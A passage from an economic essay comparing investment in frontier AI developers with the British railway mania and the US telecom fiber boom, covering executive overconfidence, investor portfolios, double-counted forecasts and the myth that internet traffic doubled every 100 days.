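Altman and Zuckerberg have since argued more broadly for having several developers. Altman said in June 2026 that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). Zuckerberg wrote in August that superintelligence should be distributed widely (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund*, 2026). On that view, a developer can be useful without coming first, which also helps anyone who has to justify a very large budget.

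### Earning money in second place

SpaceX earns money from AI developers that are ahead of it. Its AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. Besides its $1.25-billion-a-month deal with Anthropic, SpaceX rents spare computing capacity to Alphabet for $920 million a month, according to *The Warring States Period*, and can use the money to train new models. The two contracts would bring in about $26 billion a year, about four times the 2025 loss, if neither side ended them.

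Other developers can compete on price or serve customers who don't need the best model. Chinese developers have attracted users with cheap models that anyone can download, although the companies that host those models keep a good part of the revenue. FutureSearch considers Thinking Machines the startup most likely to become a great business without reaching the frontier. Such companies may fail for ordinary commercial reasons, but their decision to enter is weak evidence of whether they expect to win.

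### Executives who hold on to their options

In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2005) used stock options to measure the overconfidence of chief executives at 477 large US companies from 1980 to 1994. A chief executive's salary, reputation and shares all depend on one company, so it is usually wise to exercise valuable options early and diversify. Malmendier and Tate classified chief executives as overconfident if they repeatedly kept options they should have exercised.

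One version of the measure identified those who kept an option until its final year even though the share price was at least 40% above the price at which they could buy. On average, they earned no more by waiting than they would have by exercising earlier and investing in the stock market, so inside information is not a good explanation for the delay.

Overconfident executives' investment depended more strongly on how much cash their companies generated, especially at companies that relied on selling shares to raise money. To a chief executive who thinks shares trading at $100 are worth $150, selling $1 billion of new shares would seem like giving up $1.5 billion of value. So the executive invests eagerly when the company has its own cash, but holds back when it would have to sell shares.

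Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012) reported more favorable findings about overconfidence in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, which covers 1993 to 2003. Companies with overconfident chief executives had more volatile share prices and spent more on innovation. They also obtained more patents and citations for a given research budget, but only in innovative industries. The study measured overconfidence using stock options and press coverage, comparing how often journalists described executives as confident or optimistic with how often they used words like "cautious".

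Frontier AI is an innovative industry, so overconfident leaders could be good for their own shareholders. The study doesn't show whether an industry benefits when several such leaders compete for the same prize.

The options measure would be hard to apply to AI developers. Private companies have no daily share price, and their executives often cannot sell when they want to. Large technology companies mostly pay their leaders in shares, not options. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no stake in OpenAI. Zuckerberg's Meta shares give him control of the company, which is a reason to keep them whether or not he is optimistic.

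Anthropic could eventually be a better test. According to its prospectus, its founders will control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single special share with no economic rights. They could therefore sell ordinary shares without giving up that control, so keeping nearly all their wealth in the company would be a somewhat clearer sign of confidence. Taxes, donations and limits on sales after the listing would still make their holdings harder to interpret.

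Malmendier and Tate's theory fits some developers better than others. Meta and Alphabet generate a lot of cash, so overconfident leaders there would tend to overinvest. A startup has to sell shares, which an overconfident founder should be reluctant to do because he or she thinks they are undervalued. Yet Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. It looks more like a company taking money while investors are eager to provide it than one that considers its shares badly undervalued.

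### Investors who need only one winner

Many developers can get funding without anyone overestimating their chances of winning. Suppose a fund pays $1 billion for a stake in each of ten developers. Exactly one will win, each has a 10% chance, and the winner's stake will be worth $15 billion. The fund spends $10 billion and receives $15 billion whichever developer wins, even though the ten chances add up to only 100%.

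Radical Ventures describes investors' thinking in much the same way. It expects most neolabs to fail to reach the frontier, but thinks the one that succeeds may justify a whole portfolio. In its middle scenario, a larger company absorbs the startup's people and technology.

Spreading money across developers doesn't make bad investments good. If the winning stake were worth only $8 billion, the fund would be certain to lose $2 billion. But diversifying does remove the risk that would stop a more cautious investor, who could afford to back only one developer and would have a 90% chance of losing everything.

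A fund that owns part of every developer should be wary of new ones. If an equally good eleventh developer enters, the fund would pay another $1 billion and still receive only $15 billion. An outside investor would see a one-in-eleven chance of $15 billion, worth about $1.4 billion, and might pay $1 billion for it. The newcomer would lower the other ten developers' chances of winning, but only the fund has a reason to care, because it owns part of them.

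Such a fund has more reason to back another developer if that developer is trying a different approach. Some neolabs train models on video or robot data, and others rely on trial and error in simulations. If the current approach stops improving, one of them may succeed where all the established developers fail.

Investors can also limit their losses. *The Warring States Period* points to the liquidation preference, a term that lets investors recover their money before other shareholders receive anything. An investor who pays $1 billion for 20% of a startup would get $300 million from a $1.5 billion sale if the proceeds were split by ownership, but $1 billion with a liquidation preference. The term protects investors less when a buyer hires the staff without buying the company, and Radical Ventures warns that they may then receive little or nothing.

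Some backers have reasons to invest other than owning part of the winner. Radical Ventures ranks the chipmaker Nvidia as the most active investor in companies that build AI models, and Nvidia can sell chips to all of them. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Altss, and also sells cloud services. Governments often want a domestic developer even if it never leads the world. S&P Global cites a 530 billion won program in South Korea and a $1.25 billion program in India. A British government fund has a stake in Ineffable.

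Investors' beliefs are hard to infer from what they fund. FutureSearch argues that people who back neolabs must doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development, since OpenAI and Anthropic would then be impossible to catch. *The Warring States Period* suggests nearly the opposite, that some invest because the first developer to achieve such a breakthrough could win almost everything. A fund's internal estimates of each startup's chances of winning would show which explanation is closer to the truth, and whether those chances add up to more than 100%.

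## The British and American railway booms

Unlike AI developers and their investors, who keep most of their forecasts private, British railway promoters of the 1840s had to defend theirs before Parliament, so historians can compare those forecasts with the results. The new lines were much less profitable than planned, partly because several promoters had counted on the same passengers and partly because construction cost far more than the engineers had estimated.

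### From a few good lines to a mania

Britain's first modern passenger railway, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830 and was soon paying its shareholders 9 to 10% a year. It inspired a first boom in the mid-1830s. Share prices collapsed and construction ran far over budget, but within a few years many of the new lines were paying well, which seemed to show that the doubters had been wrong. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls this boom both wildly speculative and profitable for investors.

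Good harvests and low interest rates set off a second, much larger boom in 1843. A railway company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the record of approvals shows how fast plans grew. The figures below come from Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010).

| Year | Miles authorized | Miles open | Railway investment as a share of GDP | Revenue per mile open |
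|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 2,044 | 1.0% | £2,202 |
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 | 1.0% | £2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 | 2.4% | £2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 | 5.2% | £2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | 7.3% | £2,129 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,345 | 5.7% | £1,833 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | 2.5% | £1,918 |

Parliament authorized about 9,800 miles of railway between 1844 and 1848. The network had grown by only about 5,300 miles by 1852, so companies left much of the authorized track unbuilt or built it decades later. Even so, railways accounted for half of all investment in Britain in 1847.

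Investors could buy railway shares with a small deposit, and the company later made "calls" for the rest as it built the line. Suppose a £50 share required a deposit of £5. If buyers came to think the fully paid share would be worth £55, the part-paid share would double to £10. If they expected £45 instead, the part-paid share would be worth nothing, and its owner would still owe £45.

Railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845. That autumn the potato crop failed, the Bank of England raised interest rates, and promoters submitted about 800 schemes by Parliament's November 30 deadline. In *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, Campbell (2012) suggests that investors valued shares less once they saw how many lines might be built.

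Parliament approved the most miles in 1846, after share prices had peaked, and spending peaked in 1847. Britain had a banking panic that autumn, which ended when the government told the Bank of England to lend more than the law allowed. Construction continued. Odlyzko explains that companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it.

Dividends at the established railways fell from 7.3% of paid-in capital in July 1847 to 2.9% at the end of 1850, according to Campbell. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. An investor who bought shares in the established railways at the peak and held them until the end of 1850 lost about 44%, even after counting dividends.

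### Counting the same passengers several times

Railway companies hired specialists called traffic takers to forecast revenue. Observers stood beside the roads along the planned route for two weeks and counted the stagecoaches. The traffic taker then estimated the number of coach passengers, doubled it, expecting faster travel to attract more people, and assumed that each passenger would pay about two pence a mile.

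This method worked surprisingly well for the lines of the 1830s because its errors tended to cancel out. On the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway, for example, passenger numbers in early 1843 were 50% above forecast, but passengers paid 35% less per mile and took 20% shorter trips.

In the 1840s, however, promoters planned many lines close together. Suppose 1,000 people a day travel between two towns by coach, and three companies each propose a railway that would suit them. Each company's traffic taker forecasts 2,000 passengers, so together the companies expect 6,000, although the method predicts only 2,000 in total. Members of Parliament often asked traffic takers whether they had allowed for competing proposals, and the answer was usually no. The standard forecasting method therefore included the same competition neglect that Greenwood and Hanson found among shipowners.

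The promoters of a branch line to the spa town of Harrogate forecast revenue of £20,000 a year, expecting to have the town to themselves. Three lines ended up serving Harrogate, and this one earned £10,557. It also cost four times the original estimate.

Odlyzko's rough figures for the new lines as a whole show revenue 30 to 40% below forecast, construction costs about 50% above plan, and running costs taking half of revenue instead of 40%. Suppose a company planned to spend £100 on a line, earn £11.40 a year and keep £6.84 after running costs, a return of about 7%. If the line costs £150 and earns £7.41, and the company keeps half, the return is 2.5%. Either the missing revenue or the extra construction cost alone would have reduced the return to about 4.5%. In proportional terms, each accounts for about two-fifths of the fall, and the larger share of revenue spent on running costs accounts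 for the rest.

Odlyzko thinks competing lines were probably the main reason for the missing revenue. The national figures fit this explanation. Total railway revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850 despite a weak economy, but the length of line open rose by 170%. Demand for train travel was substantial, though not high enough to fill competing lines such as the three railways to Harrogate.

### What investors could have known

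Odlyzko argues that anyone with basic arithmetic could have seen by 1846 that the revenue forecasts were too high. Coach passengers in England and Wales traveled about 358 million miles a year before the railways. Doubling that and charging two pence a mile gives about £6 million in annual revenue. Adding freight in the usual proportion brings the national total to £9 million. The traffic takers' separate forecasts added up to at least £24 million, and investors hoping for 10% returns were implicitly counting on £30 million to £60 million.

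Like adding up rivals' claimed chances of winning, this test can show that forecasts conflict but not what the right total is. The railways earned £14.4 million in 1851, 60% more than the coach figures implied, because freight and the wider economy grew. An investor who noticed the conflict could reasonably have thought the coach figures were too low.

Construction costs were a simpler warning sign. Engineers in the 1830s had typically spent twice their estimates. Those lines survived because their promoters had forecast returns of 10 to 15%, which left room for error. The traffic takers of the 1840s forecast only about 7%, when investors considered 5% normal for shares. A cost overrun of 50% would reduce a 7% return to less than 5%, even if traffic matched the forecast. Many of these lines were therefore bad investments by the expected-loss standard, on evidence available before construction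 began.

Investors mostly ignored that evidence. They treated the 7% as a cautious minimum because a few famous lines paid 10%, passenger numbers had beaten earlier forecasts, and experience seemed to have made construction cheaper. *The Times* and *The Economist* warned loudly, but mainly that the country couldn't find enough money to build so many railways. They said little about whether the railways would have enough customers.

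Campbell is more sympathetic to the investors. He compared the share prices of established railways with those of 22 other large companies in each of 417 weeks. Judged on current dividends alone, railway shares were significantly overpriced in 80 weeks. But their dividends were about to rise, and the overpricing disappeared once he allowed for changes over the next two years. When he allowed for six years of changes, the shares were again overpriced, in 41 weeks. He concludes that investors priced railways sensibly given what they expected, but could forecast only about two years ahead.

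Campbell thinks the later decline was hard to foresee, since most railways had paid dividends for only a few years and nobody could have predicted the potato blight. His result is good evidence that the boom was not simply a frenzy. It is weaker evidence that the construction was sensible, because his main test covers established lines that were already paying dividends, and because a new railway needs customers for decades, while its shareholders can sell after two years.

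Campbell and Turner used investor records in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* to show that very few investors were naive. Railway insiders invested substantial sums of their own and did no better than other experienced investors, so the mania was not simply a case of insiders cheating a gullible public.

### Beating rivals and holding them off

Some promoters expected to beat an existing railway. They favored "direct lines", which ran as straight as possible between big cities, bypassing the towns in between. Odlyzko (2016) describes their plan in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*. Existing lines had cost about £35,000 a mile, and promoters believed they could now build for about £16,000. They planned to offer a faster trip at a lower fare, and either ruin the older company or make it buy them out. In 1845 two serious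 proposals had the same name, the Direct London and Manchester Railway.

These promoters misjudged their advantage in two ways. Construction cost more than they had hoped, and there were fewer long-distance passengers to win. The Manchester and Leeds Railway had expected an average trip of 31 miles, but the average in 1843 was 14. Most people used the train to reach a nearby town, which a direct line often missed. Almost everyone made this mistake. Even the prime minister, Robert Peel, was enthusiastic about direct lines, so the mistake reflected a shared error about demand more than each promoter's belief in his own superior ability.

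Established railways, rather than newcomers, carried out most of the expansion, according to McCartney (2024) in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial failure in mid-Victorian Britain?*, argue that these companies added routes and bought other railways to defend their positions, and may have done worse otherwise. That resembles the Tullock contest, in which firms that know their odds still together spend most of the prize's value. McCartney replies that the established railways began the expansion themselves, which would mean they were defending their positions in a race they had started.

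An inquiry into the York and North Midland Railway found that lines authorized before the railway mania earned 7% or more, while those authorized in 1846 earned less than 0.1%.

### What Parliament let through

Parliament rejected about half of the railway schemes that reached its committees in both 1845 and 1846, even though the number of schemes more than doubled. It passed 121 railway acts from 249 schemes in 1845 and 272 from 558 in 1846, or 49% in both years. A committee could choose between two rival lines, but it was much worse at judging how many railways the country could support.

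Members of Parliament could not vote directly on railways in which they had an interest, but they could trade votes with colleagues. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021), in *Private benefits, public vices: railways and logrolling in the nineteenth-century British Parliament*, estimate that vote trading accounted for nearly a quarter of the bills approved, at a cost to society of between a third of 1% and 1% of GDP.

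In *The World's First Railway System* (2009), the economist Mark Casson designed an alternative to the network Britain built. He estimates that it would have served the country equally well in 1914 with 13,000 miles of railway instead of 20,000, and would have cost about 25% less to build. Casson blames much of the waste on Parliament's decision in 1845 to stop relying on advice from a government railway department.

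Odlyzko accepts the design but doubts that planners would have produced it. They would have had to foresee the traffic of 1914, but companies in the 1840s could not forecast even the traffic of the 1850s. Planners might also have built more direct lines, since officials and ministers liked them too. John Hawkshaw, a leading engineer, made this point in 1852, and none of the eminent colleagues present is recorded as disagreeing. Odlyzko's evidence makes it hard to believe that Casson's network was the best that could have been built with the knowledge of the time, as Railway Gazette's *Book review* describes it. The 35% is better read as the result of going first and planning badly over 80 years than as the excess caused by the mania.

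These estimates measure different things, so they can't be added up to 100%. Errors in forecasting revenue and construction costs explain about 80% of the shortfall in returns, and much of the revenue error came from ignoring rivals. Vote trading may explain up to a quarter of the approvals, including some lines that also relied on double-counted passengers. None of the studies isolates promoters who overrated their own ability, but the large role of established companies suggests that such promoters were a minority.

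Finance made the boom possible but probably didn't drive spending to its peak. Low interest rates and small deposits helped promoters sell shares in 1844 and 1845. By 1847, when spending was highest, money was scarce and share prices had been falling for two years. Companies were carrying out commitments they had made when money was easy to raise.

### American railroads and their bondholders

American railroads relied more on debt and government help than British ones did. Those built through newly opened territory often received land grants, and they sold the land to settlers whose crops they hoped to carry. The national network doubled between 1865 and 1873, to about 70,000 miles. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after struggling to sell bonds for the Northern Pacific, the railroad with the largest land grant. A financial panic followed.

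Builders added about 70,000 more miles of track in the 1880s, some of it right beside existing lines. The Nickel Plate line from Buffalo to Chicago ran parallel to a railroad controlled by the Vanderbilt family, who bought the new line in 1882, almost as soon as it opened. The West Shore followed the Vanderbilts' New York Central up the Hudson River, went bankrupt in 1884 and was later leased to its rival. A promoter who expects a buyout can profit from a railroad that nobody needs, much as the founders of a failed AI startup can profit if a larger company hires them.

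A British railway that was short of revenue could cut its dividend, but an American one still owed interest on its bonds and could end up in receivership if it missed a payment. In receivership, a court appoints someone to run the company while its creditors settle their claims. By the middle of 1894, after another panic, about a quarter of the country's track belonged to railroads in receivership, though most of the trains kept running. The Northern Pacific was in receivership for the second time.

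### What the losses bought

In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) asked three historians of the railway mania, including Odlyzko and Turner, about the popular view that investors lost their money but Britain got its railways. He found them "less sanguine".

Economists have estimated the value of railways by asking what a country would have lost without them. Robert Fogel, in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), estimated that moving farm products by canal and wagon instead would have cost the United States a little under 3% of national income in 1890. In 2016, Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck measured how railroads improved each county's access to markets and found that removing all railroads would have reduced the value of farmland by 60%, an annual loss of about 3.2% of national income. Both estimates cover agriculture and leave out most of the gains to passengers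 and manufacturers, so the full benefit was larger.

But these studies compare all the railroads with none, whereas overbuilding depends on what the last few thousand miles added. If Casson is right, Britain could have had the same service from 13,000 miles, and the other 7,000 added almost nothing, however valuable the network was as a whole.

Ordinary British shareholders paid for most of the excess. Charlotte Brontë's railway shares, first issued at £50 each, rose to £120 and were down to £20 by late 1849. She wrote that many others had lost almost their daily bread. Shareholders in companies that larger railways bought or leased almost always did very well, because the larger railways had promised them high fixed payments. Lenders and lawyers also did very well. Passengers gained too, as the average fare fell from 1.8 pence a mile in 1845 to 1.5 pence in 1848.

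Later customers gained the most, because the railways were still there when demand caught up. Iron rails wore out, but the land, bridges, tunnels and embankments lasted for generations. Revenue per mile did not return to its 1845 level until 1856. By 1913 it had more than doubled, on a network more than twice as long. Anthropic leases its chips for five years. If AI companies had to wait 11 years for demand to catch up, as the railways did, they might still have useful buildings and power lines, but they would need to replace the chips.

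## The telecom fiber boom of 1996 to 2002

In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies built far more long-distance capacity than their customers could use. From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the capacity of the country's long-distance fiber grew about 500-fold while demand grew about fourfold, according to Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*. Unlike British railway promoters, who had each made a separate forecast and ignored the others, many telecom companies relied on the same incorrect forecast, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days.

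### Expensive trenches and cheap fiber

An optical fiber is a strand of glass that carries data as pulses of laser light. Laying fiber between cities requires a continuous strip of land, so companies ran it along railroads, highways and gas pipelines. Qwest started as a division of the Southern Pacific Railroad, and Williams was a pipeline company.

Digging a trench costs much more than putting extra fiber in it. Suppose a mile of trench costs $100,000, and three spare conduits (empty tubes that can hold fiber later) add $15,000. Reopening the trench to add them later would cost $115,000, so a company should lay them now if it sees more than a 13% chance of needing them. Odlyzko (2023) recalls in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* that carriers commonly laid four conduits and put fiber in only one. Empty conduits are therefore weak evidence of overbuilding.

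The web gave companies a reason to build, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone markets to competition and required established local companies to lease parts of their networks to newcomers. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that such changes in technology and regulation are needed to explain the boom. Annual investment by publicly traded telecom service companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Companies borrowed much of the money. Telecom companies' share of new US high-yield bonds, which are riskier than other bonds, rose from about 15% in 1997 to close to half in 2000.

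Companies could see their rivals digging. In Washington, D.C., a consultant told Gerena, a writer for the Richmond Fed, that each company was laying fiber next to fiber another had laid a month earlier. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium.

Meanwhile, engineers learned to send many colors of light through the same fiber. Odlyzko estimates that companies increased the miles of fiber fivefold and that better equipment let each fiber carry 100 times as much, which gives the 500-fold total. Much of this capacity could not be used until a company bought lasers and switches to "light" the fiber. But by 2002 a single fiber with the best equipment could carry 800 gigabits per second, while the combined traffic on all US internet backbones, the main long-distance lines, averaged about 300.

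Carriers were using only 2.7% of their fiber after the crash, according to one widely quoted estimate. The cost of adding bandwidth had fallen by about 54% a year between 1996 and 2001, or 98% in total, so companies with old debts had to compete at prices based on much cheaper equipment. Telecom shares lost roughly $2 trillion in value beginning in March 2000, and the US industry cut more than 180,000 jobs.

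### How one company's capacity became everyone's traffic

Internet traffic did grow that fast for a while. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then researchers at AT&T, compiled the available measurements. Their paper *Growth of the Internet* (2001) estimates that traffic on US backbones rose from 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996. Traffic roughly doubled each year before and after that period.

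The 100-day figure came from UUNET, a large backbone operator owned by the telephone company WorldCom. Odlyzko explained to a network engineers' mailing list in 2010 that UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, and the WorldCom executive John Sidgmore were mostly describing the capacity of UUNET's own network. A paper from the software company Inktomi attributed the claim about all internet traffic to O'Dell, and Odlyzko found that the US government had relied on that paper.

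The U.S. Department of Commerce report *The Emerging Digital Economy* (April 1998) credited the estimate to UUNET in one chapter but stated it as fact in the introduction. The Associated Press then attributed it to the government.

The figure was doubtful even as a description of UUNET's capacity. Doubling every 100 days means growing more than twelvefold a year, but O'Dell's own slides showed the company's US network growing about sevenfold a year between 1997 and 1999. Sidgmore said in early 1998 that UUNET's bandwidth was growing tenfold a year while WorldCom's internet revenue only doubled. Coffman and Odlyzko, in *The size and growth rate of the internet* (1998), noted that UUNET had not cut its prices, so it is hard to see how customers could have been using ten times as much.

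The claim spread anyway. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wrote that in 1999 data traffic was doubling every 90 days. James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told analysts in 2000 that because of this kind of growth, American fiber could not possibly meet demand within a few years. Odlyzko quotes both men in *Internet growth*. Jack Grubman, a prominent telecom analyst, thought shares in companies with a lot of bandwidth were "good values at any price".

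Over three years, traffic that doubles annually grows eightfold. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows nearly 2,000-fold, or about 250 times as much, because it doubles almost 11 times. The table applies the 100-day rate to December 1996 traffic.

| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
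| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

Anyone could have checked whether it was plausible that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculates that at that rate, traffic would have grown 17-million-fold from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. Each of 500 million users would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most of them had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

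Companies made a second mistake by applying the internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only 10% of the bandwidth and was growing by 100% a year. Telephone calls used 45% and were growing by 10%, and private data lines used the other 45% and were growing by 40%. At those rates, total demand would grow about fourfold in four years, which matches the growth Odlyzko reports.

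If internet traffic had instead doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, and the 500-fold increase in capacity would have left a severe shortage. Building more was reasonable for a company that believed the forecast, so the main question is why it believed it.

### Why people who knew better kept quiet

Some people in the industry knew that the claim was false. In Odlyzko's *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (2010), engineers who had worked on large networks since the early 1990s recalled dismissing it by the end of the decade. Newcomers at small companies tended to believe it, partly because their own traffic sometimes did grow very quickly. These recollections come from people who chose to answer a question ten years later, so they may exaggerate how much people knew at the time.

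People in the industry had reasons to stay silent. Managers at Genuity, a backbone company, decided not to publish the real figures because customers might conclude that Genuity was losing market share. Engineers elsewhere didn't want to criticize a colleague in public, and the claim also helped them win budgets.

In 2000, AT&T's internet division was still telling customers that total internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, while AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold. If the claim had been true, AT&T's market share would have been falling by 60% a year. Total traffic was only doubling, so AT&T's share was doubling too. When Odlyzko explained this to the division, many people there seemed disappointed. He notes that the story of falling behind had helped the division get money from its parent company. The division had ranked AT&T too low because it overestimated everyone else's growth,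 which is the opposite of overplacement.

New capacity also seemed to fill up at once, which gave investors another reason to believe that demand was unlimited. In 1998 the British academic network JANET doubled its link to the United States and announced brisk use of the new capacity. But Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third.

### Nineteen networks, but fewer trenches

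The US had four large long-distance fiber networks in the early 1990s and 19 national networks by 2001. Hogendorn (2004) investigated whether that was too many in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*. He used company filings, press releases and maps to work out which routes each company owned and which it had leased or swapped. Companies could buy the right to use a rival's conduit or fiber, typically for 20 years, so a single trench might be part of several "national networks".

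| | 1996 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Route miles, including shared ones | 104,444 | 396,125 |
| Route miles that companies owned | 100,943 | 210,516 |
| Equivalent number of equal-sized firms, all miles | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| Equivalent number of equal-sized firms, owned miles | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| Revenue per mile, all miles (1990 = 1) | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Revenue per mile, owned miles (1990 = 1) | 1.08 | 0.66 |

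Owned routes account for only 38% of the increase in total miles after 1996. Some carriers, including Global Crossing, owned none of their US routes.

Hogendorn also tested for preemption, which means building early to claim an opportunity before rivals do. Using about 100 company-year observations, he examined whether companies were more likely to expand substantially when their rivals were expanding. Small companies were, but those with more than about 11% of the industry's miles seemed to hold back. This fits a race in which newcomers discouraged incumbents from expanding, but the difference between large and small companies was statistically clear at only one of the four thresholds he used to define a substantial expansion. The preemption model mostly fitted poorly for owned miles.

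Hogendorn concludes that entry was excessive only in the leasing and swapping, and that companies did not dig too many new routes. But he counted miles of route, so a trench with one cable counts as much as a trench with ten, and his data can't show whether companies laid too much fiber. Revenue per owned mile also fell by a third from its 1990 level, though he used revenue for the whole US telecom industry because most carriers did not report revenue separately for their long-distance networks.

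His study does explain how so many competitors could enter without each digging its own trench. Suppose three companies own trenches along a route, and a newcomer offers one of them $50 million for access. The newcomer's arrival would reduce each owner's profit by $30 million. The owners would lose $90 million in total, so as a group they would do better if they all refused. But an owner who expects another to sell also expects to lose the $30 million either way, so it may as well take the $50 million.

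Most of the new national networks filed for bankruptcy. AT&T, Sprint, Qwest and Level 3 never did, so Hogendorn's claim that almost all of the national networks were in bankruptcy in 2002 goes too far. Leased capacity was easier to abandon than a railroad. EPIK, a Florida company, went from 11,500 route miles to 1,244 within a year.

### Building until demand runs out

An industry could also overshoot demand even if everyone is rational. In the model in *Shakeouts and Market Crashes* (Barbarino and Jovanovic, 2004), nobody knows how large the market is. Firms keep adding capacity as long as they can sell it all, and they learn the market's size only when capacity exceeds demand. The price then collapses and the new capacity is worthless.

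Optimism can grow until the moment of the crash if most new markets are small and a few are enormous. In the version of their model that Barbarino and Jovanovic fitted to telecom, the chance that a market known to be larger than K is also larger than L is (K/L) to the power of 0.57. An industry that has sold 10 units therefore has a 5.3% chance of overshooting if it adds one more, but at 100 units the chance is only 0.6%. Each success is evidence that the market is one of the large ones, so firms build more each year. If building also becomes more expensive as the industry builds faster, existing capacity becomes more valuable and share prices rise, even though earnings per unit of capacity stay the same.

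Barbarino and Jovanovic conclude that telecom companies expanded too slowly. A firm that builds more helps everyone learn how large the market is, but it has no reason to consider the benefit to others. If all the companies had expanded faster, the industry would have learned the market's size earlier and the crash would have come sooner.

The model explains well why rising share prices before a crash don't prove that investors were irrational, but it is a poor guide to the fiber glut. Barbarino and Jovanovic used sales to represent capacity when they fitted the model, because firms in it sell everything they can produce until the crash. Sales data omit the fiber that sat unused for years before 2000. Firms in the model can also learn about demand only by building, whereas Coffman and Odlyzko had published estimates of actual traffic in 1998. Finally, capacity in the model can exceed demand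 by no more than the last round of construction, which is hard to reconcile with capacity growing 125 times as much as demand.

Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) have since applied a similar model to technology booms. They add that several firms racing for a winner-takes-all prize can together produce such a boom, and they think this is closer to the situation in AI.

### What the builders hoped for

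A company that believed Crowe's argument about a fiber shortage could expect enough customers for everyone, and so could expect to profit without being better than its rivals. McCarthy's *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us* likewise attributes the surge of 2000 to overly optimistic profit expectations across the communications industries. This was mostly a shared error about demand, though Hogendorn's results suggest that some smaller companies were also racing for position.

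A company could also build a network and sell it. Williams sold its first national network to WorldCom in 1995 and then built a second one. Anyone who had watched the first sale could have thought that a network didn't need many customers to be worth building. In 2001 Williams spun off Williams Communications Group, the telecom subsidiary that owned the second network, and it filed for bankruptcy in April 2002.

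The Cato Institute's *Who Killed Telecom* blames the FCC for crowding too many firms into the industry by giving newcomers cheap access to existing networks. That policy may explain much of the entry into local telephone service, but it is a less convincing explanation for the national fiber networks, whose owners chose to sell access to one another.

Fraud probably did more to hide the bust than to cause the boom. In 2002 WorldCom admitted that it had recorded billions of dollars in ordinary running costs as investments, which greatly inflated its profits. The company filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history that July, and the total misstatement eventually reached about $11 billion. But most of the false entries date from 2000 or later, when the industry had already dug most of its new routes. The claim about traffic growth was older and did more damage. It may have started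 as a misunderstanding, but UUNET's chief operating officer was still saying in September 2000 that *usage* had doubled every three months for five years.

### Who got the spare fiber

In 2001 Coffman and Odlyzko expected supply and demand to be roughly in balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling annually. But a simple calculation suggests that if capacity had grown 125 times as much as demand, demand would have needed seven more annual doublings to catch up, which would have taken until about 2008. The industry took most of the decade to absorb the surplus.

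Odlyzko's impression, which he offers without firm data, is that carriers never lit much of the fiber they laid around 2000 because better fiber came on the market. In some places they instead blew the new fiber through empty plastic conduits, which were cheap and turned out to be a better investment than some of the older fiber.

Buyers of bankrupt networks paid a small fraction of the original cost, most of which shareholders and bondholders had covered. According to an OECD estimate that the Australian website Caslon cites, American companies sold foreign buyers more than $30 billion of international telecom infrastructure for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004. The new owners had invested so little that they could charge low prices and still make money, which also benefited internet companies and their users.

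### How far the comparison with AI goes

In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, or about 103 days, which is close to the 100-day figure for internet traffic. The estimate described a few record-breaking projects, but it is easy to misquote as the growth rate of total demand for compute, much as people misquoted the growth of UUNET's capacity as the growth of all internet traffic.

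Demand is easier to measure now, because Anthropic has had to publish its revenue, while most internet companies in the 1990s kept their traffic secret. But people can still extrapolate badly from accurate measurements. Internet traffic really did grow as fast as reported in 1995 and 1996, but people wrongly assumed that this growth would continue. Anthropic's revenue likewise grew at a rate that would double it in less than 100 days in the second quarter of 2026, but grew much more slowly in the third.

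Better technology could also create a surplus of compute, as it did of fiber. A 100-fold improvement over four years cut the fiber needed for a given amount of traffic by 68% a year. The price of a given level of AI capability has been falling by about 71% a year, according to Zhang and colleagues. The two figures measure different things, but in both cases usage must grow very quickly to keep existing capacity busy. AI customers have so far moved to more demanding models and tasks, whereas most long-distance bandwidth in 1997 carried telephone calls and private data lines, which could not grow nearly as fast.

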